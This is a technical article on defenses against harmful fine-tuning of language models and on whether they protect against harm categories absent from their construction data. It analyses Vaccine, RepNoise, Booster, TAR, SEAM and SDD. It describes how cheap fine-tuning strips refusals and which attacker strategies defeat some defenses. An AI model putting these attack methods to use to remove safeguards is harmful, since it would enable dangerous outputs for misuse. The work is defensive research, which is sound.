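# Whether defenses against harmful fine-tuning transfer to harm categories missing from their construction data

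## What these defenses do and what transfer would mean

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data that makes it produce harmful output. Researchers have proposed defenses that change a model in advance so that later training toward harm fails or takes more resources than an attacker has. Building such a defense requires examples of the harm it targets, and no collection of examples covers every harm. Suppose a developer builds a defense from questions and answers about violent crime and privacy violation, then publishes the model, and someone fine-tunes it on malware. The defense might hold if what it changed in the model matters for harmful requests in general, or it might fail because none of the developer's examples involved malicious code. The question of transfer is whether the defense holds in such cases, and how much that depends on the kind of defense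 and the kind of harm.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. This refusal training uses example conversations, human ratings of answers, or both. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller dataset. Each example pairs a prompt $u_i$ with a target answer $a_i$, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behavior, so as to minimize

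$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta).$$

Fine-tuning makes the target answers more probable, and the procedure is the same whether those answers are customer-service replies or phishing emails.

An attacker can carry out harmful fine-tuning by two routes. The first is through open weights, which anyone can download and retrain once the developer publishes them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of such a model can switch off any filter outside it, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI could revert a faulty update to its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The second route is hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads a dataset and the company trains the model on its own servers. In the setting described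 by *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the customer chooses the data, some fraction of it harmful, while the provider sets the training algorithm and can filter the upload. A defense for open weights has to work without any of that control, because the developer can act only before release.

A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. A GPT-4 judge gave its worst rating to 1.8% of the answers before the training and 88.8% after. Ten examples cannot supply one for each of 11 categories, so the attack generalized. The examples did not have to be harmful. Ten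 that contained nothing explicitly toxic, written to make the model put obedience first, brought the figure to 87.3% after ten passes over the data. A single pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. It is therefore harder to judge a defense category by category, since an attacker who wants help with malware may get it by training on something else.

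Those ten examples achieved refusal removal, which means undoing a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests it could already answer. An attacker may instead want knowledge acquisition, which means teaching the model harmful facts or skills that it lacked or that a developer had removed. There is reason to expect defenses against the two to transfer differently. A model applies the same habit of declining to many subjects, so a defense that preserves the habit for some subjects could plausibly preserve it for others. But facts about growing a pathogen have little to do with facts about attacking a web server, so making the former harder to learn gives no obvious protection against learning the latter.

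Some evidence supports this distinction. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, and found them no more accurate after an attack than before. They concluded that the attack drew on information the model already held. On pretraining, Casper and colleagues read the current literature as showing that removing a whole scientific domain from the training data gives durable protection, but that filtering out toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not.

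Rosati and colleagues tried to include malicious code generation in their experiments but found that the undefended models did not refuse it, so an attack had no refusal to remove. Researchers testing transfer to a new harm therefore need to check first whether the original model refuses the task and, if so, whether it is capable of doing it.

### Four conditions for a defense

Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed a common standard for such defenses in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). Their attacker has enough harmful data but cannot afford to train a model from scratch. With downloaded weights, this attacker can also alter the architecture or the training objective; through a hosted service, only the data. The defender chooses a harmfulness score $h$, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, and a threshold $\varphi$ above which a model counts as harmful.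 Let $M$ be the original model, $M^*$ the defended one, and $M^*_t$ the defended one after $t$ steps of the attack. The conditions are these:

- Resistance: in the strong form, $h(M^*_t) \le \varphi$ at every step, however long the attack runs. In the weak form the score does eventually pass the threshold, but only after more steps than the attacker can pay for.
- Stability: before any attack, $M^*$ performs about as well as $M$ on harmless tasks.
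- Generalization: the defense resists attacks that use harmful data the defender did not have.
- Trainability: $M^*$ learns new harmless tasks about as well as $M$ does, in about as many steps.

The framework's definition of resistance covers both attacks that teach a model a new harmful task and attacks that remove its refusals. The weak form of resistance is the realistic one for now. Casper and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defenses withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outsiders test them, well below the thousands that developers of defenses often report.

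The formal statement of generalization takes two subsets of all harmful data, $D_{\text{harm}}$ and $D'_{\text{harm}}$, with no example in common. The defender builds $M^*$ from $D_{\text{harm}}$ alone, and the attacker trains on $D'_{\text{harm}}$. Combined with strong resistance, the requirement is

$$h\big(M^*_t[D'_{\text{harm}}]\big) \le \varphi \quad \text{for all } t, \qquad D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \varnothing,$$

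where the brackets name the data used in the attack. $D_{\text{harm}}$ is the construction data and $D'_{\text{harm}}$ the attack data. Nothing in the formula says how different the two must be. A random split of one dataset satisfies it, and so does a pair of datasets with no subject in common.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore distinguishes two forms. In-domain generalization means that the defender's and attacker's data come from the same domain, such as different samples of toxic text. Cross-domain generalization means that they come from different domains, as when a defense built on toxic text faces an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. The most relevant test for the malware question withholds one category of a dataset from the defense and then attacks with it. This test falls between the two forms, and usage has not settled. The 2024 framework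 discusses it as a modest kind of cross-domain test. Rosati and colleagues, who ran the test a few months later, call such attacks "in-distribution" because the withheld categories still come from a dataset the defender has seen. A claim that a defense "generalizes to unseen harms" can thus be accurate even when those harms are fairly close to the ones used to build it.

Trainability is optional in the framework because a model nobody can fine-tune is at least safe from harmful fine-tuning. But it is almost essential for judging transfer, because a defense that destroys the model's ability to learn will resist every category of harm, including those its builder never considered. The framework's own small demonstration came close to this. After 75 steps of attack, the defended model's harmfulness was still 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as before any training, but the model could not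 learn a harmless task either, and its answers had decayed into strings of disconnected words.

### The datasets

Five datasets recur in the experiments on transfer. They differ in both their tasks and the harms they cover.

- BeaverTails, from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, consists of questions and answers that human annotators labeled across 14 categories of harm, among them violence, privacy violation, animal abuse and self-harm. The larger release has 333,963 annotated pairs, about 55% of them unsafe, and no category for malware.
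- HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote for the attacks described above, with 30 in each of 11 categories. The categories follow the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta and include malware, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice.
- RealToxicityPrompts, from Gehman, Gururangan, Sap and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, holds about 100,000 sentences for a model to continue, with no question to answer. An automated tool called Perspective API scores toxicity as a probability, and a prompt counts as toxic above 0.5.
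- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote them about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information, as *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explained in its first version, so that the questions could be public.
- TOFU, from Maini and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, contains biographies of authors who do not exist, which GPT-4 invented so that researchers know exactly what a model has to forget. It covers 200 authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, and its standard splits, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) lists them, mark 2, 10 or 20 of the authors for forgetting.

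TOFU contains no harmful content, but it is useful here because it isolates knowledge acquisition. A model that correctly answers questions about an invented author can only have learned the answers from the dataset.

### Six levels of difference

"Unseen harm" can mean anything from a new question about burglary to a threat nobody has described yet. The table orders these cases roughly by how far the attack data is from the construction data.

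| Level | What is new | Construction data, for example | Attack data, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examples | A random half of BeaverTails | The remaining half |
| 2 | Category in the same dataset | BeaverTails without privacy violation | BeaverTails privacy violation |
| 3 | Dataset | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
| 4 | Task format | Harmful questions and answers | Toxic text to continue |
| 5 | Knowledge domain | Hazardous biology | Offensive cybersecurity |
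| 6 | Harm composed of harmless parts | Openly harmful examples | Innocuous lessons that add up to a harmful skill |

At a minimum, a defense must work against harmful examples that were not used to build it. Huang and colleagues state as a general assumption of the field that the defender's harmful data must differ from the attacker's, since a defense against data the defender already has would be meaningless. Different examples from the same source meet that requirement.

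A held-out category from the same dataset may differ little from the categories used to build the defense. In BeaverTails, one answer can carry several labels, and Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between "discrimination" and "hate speech". Removing everything with one of these labels therefore leaves a good deal of closely related material behind. Across categories, the questions come mostly from one collection of hostile prompts released by the AI company Anthropic, and a single small model, Alpaca-7B, generated all the answers in the first BeaverTails release. A defense could in principle pass a held-out-category test by responding to the style of those answers.

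Moving to a new dataset removes some of that common style, but not all of it, because datasets with different names can share sources. Qi and colleagues took part of HEx-PHI from the same Anthropic collection and rewrote the prompts. Even so, switching to HEx-PHI was enough to break the defense that Rosati and colleagues had built on BeaverTails. A new task format may keep the same subject, such as hateful language, but require the model to continue a passage instead of answering a question.

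When the missing category is a new knowledge domain, the test usually shifts from whether fine-tuning removes refusals to whether it teaches the model new knowledge, which weakens the reasons to expect transfer. For harms made up of harmless parts, it is unclear what the construction data should contain. Separate lessons on encrypting files, copying data between machines and keeping a program running after a restart would each pass a content filter, but together they cover much of what ransomware does. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed content filters.

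The levels can also combine, as they do in the malware case. BeaverTails has no malware category, so an evaluator who defends a model with two BeaverTails categories has to get malware examples from another dataset. The attack then changes both the category and the dataset, and if the defense fails, the evaluator cannot tell which change was responsible. A second attack with crime examples from the new dataset would help separate the two. If the model is also learning to write code it could not write before, the knowledge domain has changed too.

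### Matched controls and the transfer ratio

A defense may score badly after a held-out attack because it is too weak to stop any attack of that strength, not because it fails to transfer. To check this, the evaluator runs a matched control, repeating the attack with the same number of examples and training settings but with the kind of data the defense was built on. In the opening case, that means fine-tuning the defended model on new examples of violent crime and privacy violation. If it becomes as harmful as an undefended model, the evaluator can't tell from the malware result whether the defense transfers.

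The matched control keeps the defense fixed and changes the attack data. Categories differ, however, in how easily a model learns them and in how severely a classifier scores them, so a comparison between two attacks mixes those differences with the effect of the defense. The transfer ratio avoids the problem by keeping the attack fixed and changing the defense. It needs the harmfulness scores of three models after the same attack:

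$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{H_{\text{none}} - H_{\text{mismatched}}}{H_{\text{none}} - H_{\text{matched}}}$$

$H_{\text{none}}$ is the score of the undefended model. $H_{\text{mismatched}}$ is the score of a model whose construction data omitted the attacked category, and $H_{\text{matched}}$ is the score of a model whose construction data included it. The numerator is the harm that the mismatched defense prevents, and the denominator is the harm that a matched defense prevents.

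In a hypothetical example, an undefended model scores 0.70 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after fine-tuning on malware. A model with a defense built on malware examples scores 0.10, and one with the crime-and-privacy defense scores 0.40. The ratio is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.5, so the crime-and-privacy defense protects against malware fine-tuning half as well as the defense built for it. A ratio of 1 would mean that leaving out malware examples made no difference, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the defense gave no protection against malware fine-tuning. A negative ratio would mean that the mismatched defense left the model more harmful than no defense.

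The ratio is simple arithmetic on published scores, not an established measure in the field. Any faults in those scores carry over to the ratio, and it becomes unstable when the matched defense prevents little, because the denominator is then close to zero. A defense can also have a ratio of 0.9 and still leave the model harmful. If the matched defense in the example had only lowered the score to 0.60, a mismatched defense that lowered it to 0.61 would transfer almost perfectly but provide very little protection.

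## How construction data enters each kind of defense

Two defenses built from the same harmful examples could have very different transfer ratios, because they may use the examples for different purposes. One defense trains the model to refuse the prompts, while another uses the examples to estimate the direction in which an attack would push the weights. One can tell from the loss function how a defense uses its examples, and often also what an unseen harm must share with the construction data for the protection to transfer.

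In the formulas below, $\ell(\theta; D)$ is the fine-tuning loss, averaged over the prompt–answer pairs in a dataset $D$. The two forms of construction data are $D_{\text{harm}}$ and $D_{\text{ref}}$. Both contain harmful prompts, paired with harmful answers in $D_{\text{harm}}$ and with refusals or other safe answers in $D_{\text{ref}}$. $D_{\text{benign}}$ holds ordinary tasks. Braces under a formula mark the terms the defender computes on harmful examples.

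### Two strategies and four templates

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can succeed by preventing either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses by which of the two they target. Anchoring defenses are designed to stop the model from learning the harmful behavior. Self-destruction defenses let the model learn it, but are meant to make its general ability collapse in the process.

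The same survey reduces the fifteen loss functions to four templates. Each template starts from a standard alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \ell(\theta; D_{\text{ref}}) + \ell(\theta; D_{\text{benign}})$, which trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and to do ordinary tasks well.

| Template | Objective | Where harmful examples enter | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{benign}})$ | Harmful prompts with refusals, inside $L_{\text{align}}$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
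| T2, information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}) + \alpha\, R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})$ | Harmful answers, in both added terms | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| T3, look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta')$, with $\theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})$ | Harmful answers, in the simulated attack | Booster, TAR, MLAC, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
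| T4, coupling trap | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}, D_{\text{benign}})$ | Harmful prompts or answers, in the coupling term | SEAM, SDD |

In the first template, $\delta$ is a disturbance of the weights or internal activations, and $\Delta$ limits its size. $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes usable structure from the activations that harmful text produces. SimAttack simulates a short run of harmful fine-tuning, and $R$ is a penalty on the resulting model. $L_{\text{couple}}$ ties progress on harmful data to losses on benign data.

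T1 and T2 are anchoring templates, T4 is always self-destruction, and T3 can be either, depending on what $R$ penalizes. The boundaries between the templates are somewhat loose. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under T1 in their table but describe it under T3 in their text.

They argue mainly that each template contains only a limited model of the attacker, and that this explains why protection erodes under longer training. That model also includes the subject of the attack. In T2 and T3, all the information in the loss about what an attacker might teach comes from $D_{\text{harm}}$. T1 needs no harmful answers, so it depends less on guessing the attack, but it relies on a list of refusals.

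Two defenses in this section are not in the survey. Security Vectors requires control over the fine-tuning, so it cannot protect open weights, which are the survey's subject. Gradient-Sealed Unlearning came out a few months after the survey.

### Security Vectors: a gradient that is already small

A model learns from an example in proportion to how badly it predicts that example. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The size of this derivative falls from 0.9 at $p = 0.1$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

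Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, used this fact to protect a hosted model. They first train an adapter $\theta_s$, a small set of extra parameters, until the model gives harmful answers whenever the adapter is on:

$$\min_{\theta_s} \underbrace{\ell(\theta, \theta_s; D_{\text{harm}})}_{\text{harmful examples}}.$$

The provider then fine-tunes the model on the customer's data with the adapter on but frozen, so that only the main weights can change:

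$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell(\theta, \theta_s^*; D_{\text{customer}}).$$

If the customer's data contains harmful answers, the model with its adapter already predicts them, so little gradient reaches the main weights $\theta$. After training, the provider removes the adapter and serves the main weights, which have moved only slightly toward harm. But the main weights still shift during training as they learn the customer's legitimate task, and an adapter fitted to the original weights might stop working. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained the adapter while the main weights moved, updating it several times for each step they took toward the harmful data.

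The construction data for Security Vectors was only 100 question-and-answer pairs, the most harmful in a red-teaming collection from Anthropic. Protection against an unseen harm depends on whether the adapter makes the attacker's answers probable, which it could do without training on that harm. For example, an adapter trained on violent crime may make the model compliant in general, so that it also predicts the willing opening of an answer about malware. But the adapter cannot make the model predict the code that follows if the model has not learned the technical content. Security Vectors should therefore transfer better against attacks that remove refusals than against attacks that teach the model new knowledge.

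One of the experiments, designed to show that benign learning survives, supports this. Zhou and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a name, age, occupation and nationality, and fine-tuned the model on their profiles mixed with harmful data. With the adapter on, the model learned the profiles about as well as in ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter could not predict those facts, so their gradient stayed nearly full size, and nothing in the method would treat a harmful fact differently.

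### Vaccine: refusals that survive a disturbance

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) uses harmful prompts but no harmful answers. Huang, Hu and Liu first measured how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output on the same input moves from $Wx$ to $Wx + \Delta W x$. They measured this drift on the prompts used for safety training and found that it grew with the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set. They conjectured that the drift breaks the model's refusals.

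The defense rehearses the drift during safety training. It looks for weights that keep the loss on safe answers low even under the worst small disturbance of the activations:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \underbrace{\ell(\theta, \epsilon; D_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{harmful prompts, safe answers}},$$

where $\epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$ adds one vector to the output of each of the $L$ layers and $\rho$ limits their combined length. To first order, the worst disturbance points along the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations:

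$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} \ell}{\|\nabla_{(e_1, \dots, e_L)} \ell\|},$$

with $e_l$ the output of layer $l$. Each training step therefore takes two passes. The first finds this disturbance, and the second adds it and updates the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer.

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) points out that disturbing every layer requires a lot of memory, because training has to store activations, gradients and perturbations for all of them. The targeted version disturbs only some layers. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it selects them by the size of the gradient on harmful data, so the choice of harmful examples also has some influence on which layers are disturbed.

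The loss describes the attack only through the bound $\rho$, so in principle Vaccine does not distinguish fine-tuning on malware from fine-tuning on hate speech if both disturb the activations equally. Its dependence on harm categories comes from which refusals the training made robust. Suppose $D_{\text{ref}}$ covered violent crime but not malware. After an attack with malware data, the model may still refuse violent-crime questions, because the defense prepared those refusals for any drift up to $\rho$. Its refusals of malware questions had no such preparation, so whether they hold depends on how closely they resemble the refusals that did. An evaluator who fine-tunes on one harm and tests on another would therefore get a different result from one who fine-tunes and tests on the same unseen harm.

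### RepNoise: harmful text turned into noise

RepNoise, from Rosati and colleagues, uses harmful answers twice. Its loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta) = \ell(\theta; D_{\text{benign}}) - \underbrace{\beta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})}_{\text{harmful examples}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, \text{MMD}\big(Z_\theta(D_{\text{harm}}),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)}_{\text{harmful examples}}.$$

The first term keeps the model good at ordinary text. The second has a minus sign, so minimizing the total raises the loss on harmful answers (gradient ascent) and makes them unlikely. The third pushes the distribution of $Z_\theta(D_{\text{harm}})$, the activations that harmful text produces, toward Gaussian noise.

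Gradient ascent alone can make a harmful answer improbable at the output while the earlier layers still carry everything needed to produce it, so an attacker has only the last stage to repair. To address this, the noise term works layer by layer. The theory behind it uses a divergence between distributions that is hard to estimate for activations, so RepNoise instead uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be computed directly from two samples of vectors. MMD compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them, and it is near zero when the samples look alike.

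Rosati and colleagues derive the approach from a result about training paths. They model the probability that fine-tuning leads from some starting weights to weights that fit a given dataset. They prove that, under their approximation, this probability is lowest when the starting model's activations carry as little information as possible about that dataset's inputs. The theorem covers one dataset at a time, so it gives no guarantee for a second dataset whose inputs the activations still represent well. Rosati and colleagues claim protection only against in-distribution attacks.

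For RepNoise to cover an unseen harm, the model has to process text about that harm using the features that the noise term scrambled. This seems plausible when the construction data covers one kind of abusive language and the unseen harm is another, but less so when the unseen harm is malware, which consists largely of ordinary code. If the benign data includes programming, the first term of the loss preserves the features for reading and writing code, and the defense can only act on the features that distinguish malicious code from ordinary code.

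### Booster and TAR: attacks simulated during training

A look-ahead defense rehearses harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights according to the result. The simplest version rehearses a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, add a penalty to the usual alignment loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta; D_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda \underbrace{\left[ \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}) - \ell\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|};\, D_{\text{harm}}\right) \right]}_{\text{harmful examples}}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}).$$

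The bracketed term is how much one normalized step of size $\alpha$ on harmful data would lower the harmful loss. Keeping it small limits the effect of an attack's first step. The exact gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Huang and colleagues treat the second-order factor as a constant. Each update needs three gradients: one on the alignment data, one on harmful data at the current weights, and one on harmful data after the simulated step.

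For a small step, the bracket is approximately $\alpha \|g\|$, so Booster flattens the loss on $D_{\text{harm}}$ around the released weights. The formula does not include the gradient $g'$ of an unseen harm. Training shrinks $g'$ only to the extent that the changes that shrink $g$ also shrink $g'$, which could happen if both harms rely on the same weights to turn a refusal into compliance. The original results did not depend on this happening across subjects, because the 5,000 harmful construction examples and the attack data came from the same distribution, an enriched version of BeaverTails.

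TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses much longer attacks. Its objective, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} \underbrace{\big[ L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}) \big]}_{\text{harmful examples, used twice}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{benign}}).$$

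Each $A$ is a simulated attacker that fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. $L_{\text{TR}}$ then measures how well the safeguard has held up in the attacked copy, and the retain term keeps both the model's predictions on benign text and its internal activations close to what they were. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Install an initial safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this maps the activations of hazardous text to fixed random vectors.
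2. Draw an attacker and fine-tune a copy of the current model with it.
3. At points along the attack, compute $L_{\text{TR}}$ on harmful examples that the simulated attacker did not train on.
4. Apply the resulting gradients to the original weights, as if the attack had shifted those weights by a constant amount, and add the gradient of the retain term.
5. Repeat, 750 times in the experiments on dangerous knowledge.

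For each domain, Tamirisa and colleagues used 80% of the hazardous text for the simulated attacks in this loop and kept the other 20% to compute $L_{\text{TR}}$.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ depends on the kind of harm. For dangerous knowledge, it rewards high entropy, so that the attacked model still spreads its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary when it reads hazardous text. An earlier approach, maximizing the attacker's loss, worked badly because the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps and then fall again. For refusals, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is a preference loss that is low when the attacked model still favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

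Both uses of the data limit what TAR can be expected to cover. The simulated attackers train the model on hazardous biology, and the loss tests it on the same subject. No term in the loss covers how the model should behave on exploit code after training on exploit code, and Tamirisa and colleagues built a separate safeguarded model for each of their three domains. Protection would reach another domain only if the weights that block relearning in biology also blocked it there.

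An ablation in the same study shows that TAR's protection depends closely on which attackers it rehearses. Some attackers train first on harmless text and only then switch to hazardous biology. When this type was left out of the training set of attackers, two such attacks brought the model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions back to 58.7% on average, where guessing gives 25%. With the type included, accuracy after the same attacks was 29.7%. The subject was the same in both cases, and only the order of the attacker's data had changed. Including this type also lowered average accuracy over all 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the two attacks account for only about 2 of those 10 points. Rehearsing one more type of attacker thus gave some protection against others, which suggests that rehearsing more subjects might do the same.

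The harmless data matters too, because the loss actively preserves any harm that slips into $D_{\text{benign}}$, whereas a harm missing from $D_{\text{harm}}$ may just go unprotected. In the first release of TAR, the instruction-following data used for the retain term contained a lot of hazardous text. The model kept that knowledge, and prompts alone could draw it out. The weakness disappeared after the team cleaned the data and retrained the model.

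### CTRAP, SEAM and SDD: harmful training that damages the model

Self-destruction defenses are designed to make a model lose general ability as it learns harmful behavior. The three main ones do this in different ways, so an unseen harm must meet different conditions to trigger each one.

CTRAP, from Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, is a look-ahead defense like Booster, but what it wants from the simulated attack is a broken model. It defines collapse as predicting one fixed token $e$, such as "error", whatever the context:

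$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,a) \sim D}\left[ -\frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(e \mid u, a_{<t}; \theta) \right].$$

It then trains the model to be well aligned where it stands and close to collapse one harmful step away:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\Big(\theta - \alpha \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})}_{\text{harmful examples}};\, D_{\text{general}}\Big).$$

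$D_{\text{align}}$ contains both refusals and helpful conversations, and $D_{\text{general}}$ is ordinary dialogue. The harmful examples only set a direction in weight space, which Yi and colleagues computed from 5,000 examples in the BeaverTails family. An attacker who trains on an unseen harm moves the weights in some other direction and triggers the collapse only if that direction leads into the same unstable region. CTRAP also has to stay inactive during benign fine-tuning, so a harm whose updates resemble those of an ordinary task more than those of BeaverTails would probably not trigger the collapse.

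SEAM makes the link explicit. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compare two gradients at the same weights: $g_a$, computed on harmful examples, and $g_b$, computed on benign ones. The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{-\ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})}_{\text{harmful examples}} + \alpha \underbrace{\ell(\theta; D_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{same prompts, refusals}} + \beta\, \cos\big(\underbrace{g_a(\theta)}_{\text{harmful examples}}, g_b(\theta)\big).$$

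The cosine of the angle between two vectors ranges from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimizing it pushes the harmful and benign gradients in opposite directions, so a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss. The first term makes the attack start further from its goal, so it needs more steps, and each step does more damage. The implementation takes the logarithm of this term to limit its growth. The second term trains the model to refuse, and Wang and colleagues report that it also preserves the model's usefulness better than training on benign data would.

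Differentiating a cosine between gradients also requires second derivatives. SEAM avoids them by moving the weights a small distance along one gradient and measuring how much the other changes. In the main experiments, $D_{\text{harm}}$ was 4,000 examples from BeaverTails, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and the benign data was 4,000 examples from Alpaca.

The geometry lets us work out what happens with an unseen harm. Let $g_n$ be the gradient on the new harm. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ along it, the benign loss changes by approximately

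$$-\eta\, \|g_n\|\, \|g_b\| \cos(g_n, g_b).$$

A negative cosine means that the attack damages the model, and a positive one means that it does not. SEAM's training fixes $\cos(g_a, g_b)$ but never computes $\cos(g_n, g_b)$. If $r = \cos(g_n, g_a)$ is the similarity between the two harms and $c = \cos(g_a, g_b)$ is the opposition that SEAM achieved, then geometry gives only a range:

$$rc - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(1 - c^2)}\ \le\ \cos(g_n, g_b)\ \le\ rc + \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(1 - c^2)}.$$

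Suppose SEAM reached $c = -0.8$ on violent crime and privacy violation, and the gradient for malware has similarity $r = 0.5$ with the gradients for those harms. Then $rc = -0.4$ and the square root is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.36} \approx 0.52$, so the cosine between the malware gradient and the benign gradient could be anywhere from −0.92 to +0.12. At −0.92, the trap works even better on malware than on the harms it was built for. At +0.12, the trap is gone, and training on malware slightly improves the model's general ability.

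The sign is certain to be negative only when $r > \sqrt{1 - c^2}$. For $c = -0.8$, the new harm needs a similarity above 0.6. If SEAM had achieved $c = -0.95$, a similarity of about 0.31 would be enough. Stronger opposition on the construction data therefore widens the set of harms that the trap is guaranteed to cover, at least for the first step.

The middle of the range is $rc = -0.4$, roughly the value one would expect if the part of $g_n$ orthogonal to $g_a$ pointed in a random direction, since random directions in a space of billions of weights are almost perpendicular to any given vector. But that part need not be random. A malware tutorial and a benign coding task both teach the model to write working code, and this overlap would push the cosine upward, toward the end of the range where the trap fails. It is therefore better to measure $\cos(g_n, g_b)$ directly, which takes one gradient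 computation on each dataset. The result holds only near the released weights, because both gradients change as the attack proceeds.

Such a trap should also not be too wide, because trainability requires that benign fine-tuning on a new task does not set it off. If a defender widens the trap until it catches every update that even slightly resembles harmful training, it will also catch some legitimate users, perhaps starting with those who work on computer security or infectious disease.

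SDD, or Self-Degraded Defense, creates the link through the data alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, pair harmful questions with good answers to something else, so that a question about killing a person gets instructions for making coffee. They then run ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\min_\theta \underbrace{\ell(\theta; D_{\text{irr}})}_{\text{harmful prompts, irrelevant answers}}.$$

SDD's dataset has about 8,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with equal numbers of prompts from each of 14 categories of harm. The answers are drawn at random from two public instruction-following datasets. Because a random answer might still help with a harmful request, a separate model compares each prompt with its answer, and the procedure draws a new answer if the two are too similar. SDD needs no harmful answers, so developers don't have to collect any.

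SDD is based on the idea that fine-tuning a model to give the attacker's harmful answer $y_c$ to a prompt $x$ lowers the probability of $y_o$, the answer the model would otherwise give. In an ordinary safe model, $y_o$ is a refusal, so the attacker loses nothing useful by suppressing it. In an SDD model, $y_o$ is fluent, accurate prose, and Chen and colleagues argue that suppressing it damages the model's general ability to write such prose. They expect this to protect against new harms too, because a damaged model would also give senseless answers to harmful prompts that were not in the attacker's data.

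The argument is weakest where it moves from one prompt to all prompts. Making coffee instructions less likely after a question about murder does not logically make them less likely after a question about coffee. The accompanying theorem shows only that general ability falls under some settings of the parameters in a simplified model. In the experiments, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did fall from 47.0% to 29.3% when Chen and colleagues attacked their defended version of Llama-2-7b-chat. Their main comparison doesn't include MMLU accuracy for an undefended model after the same attack, so part of that drop could come from the attack itself.

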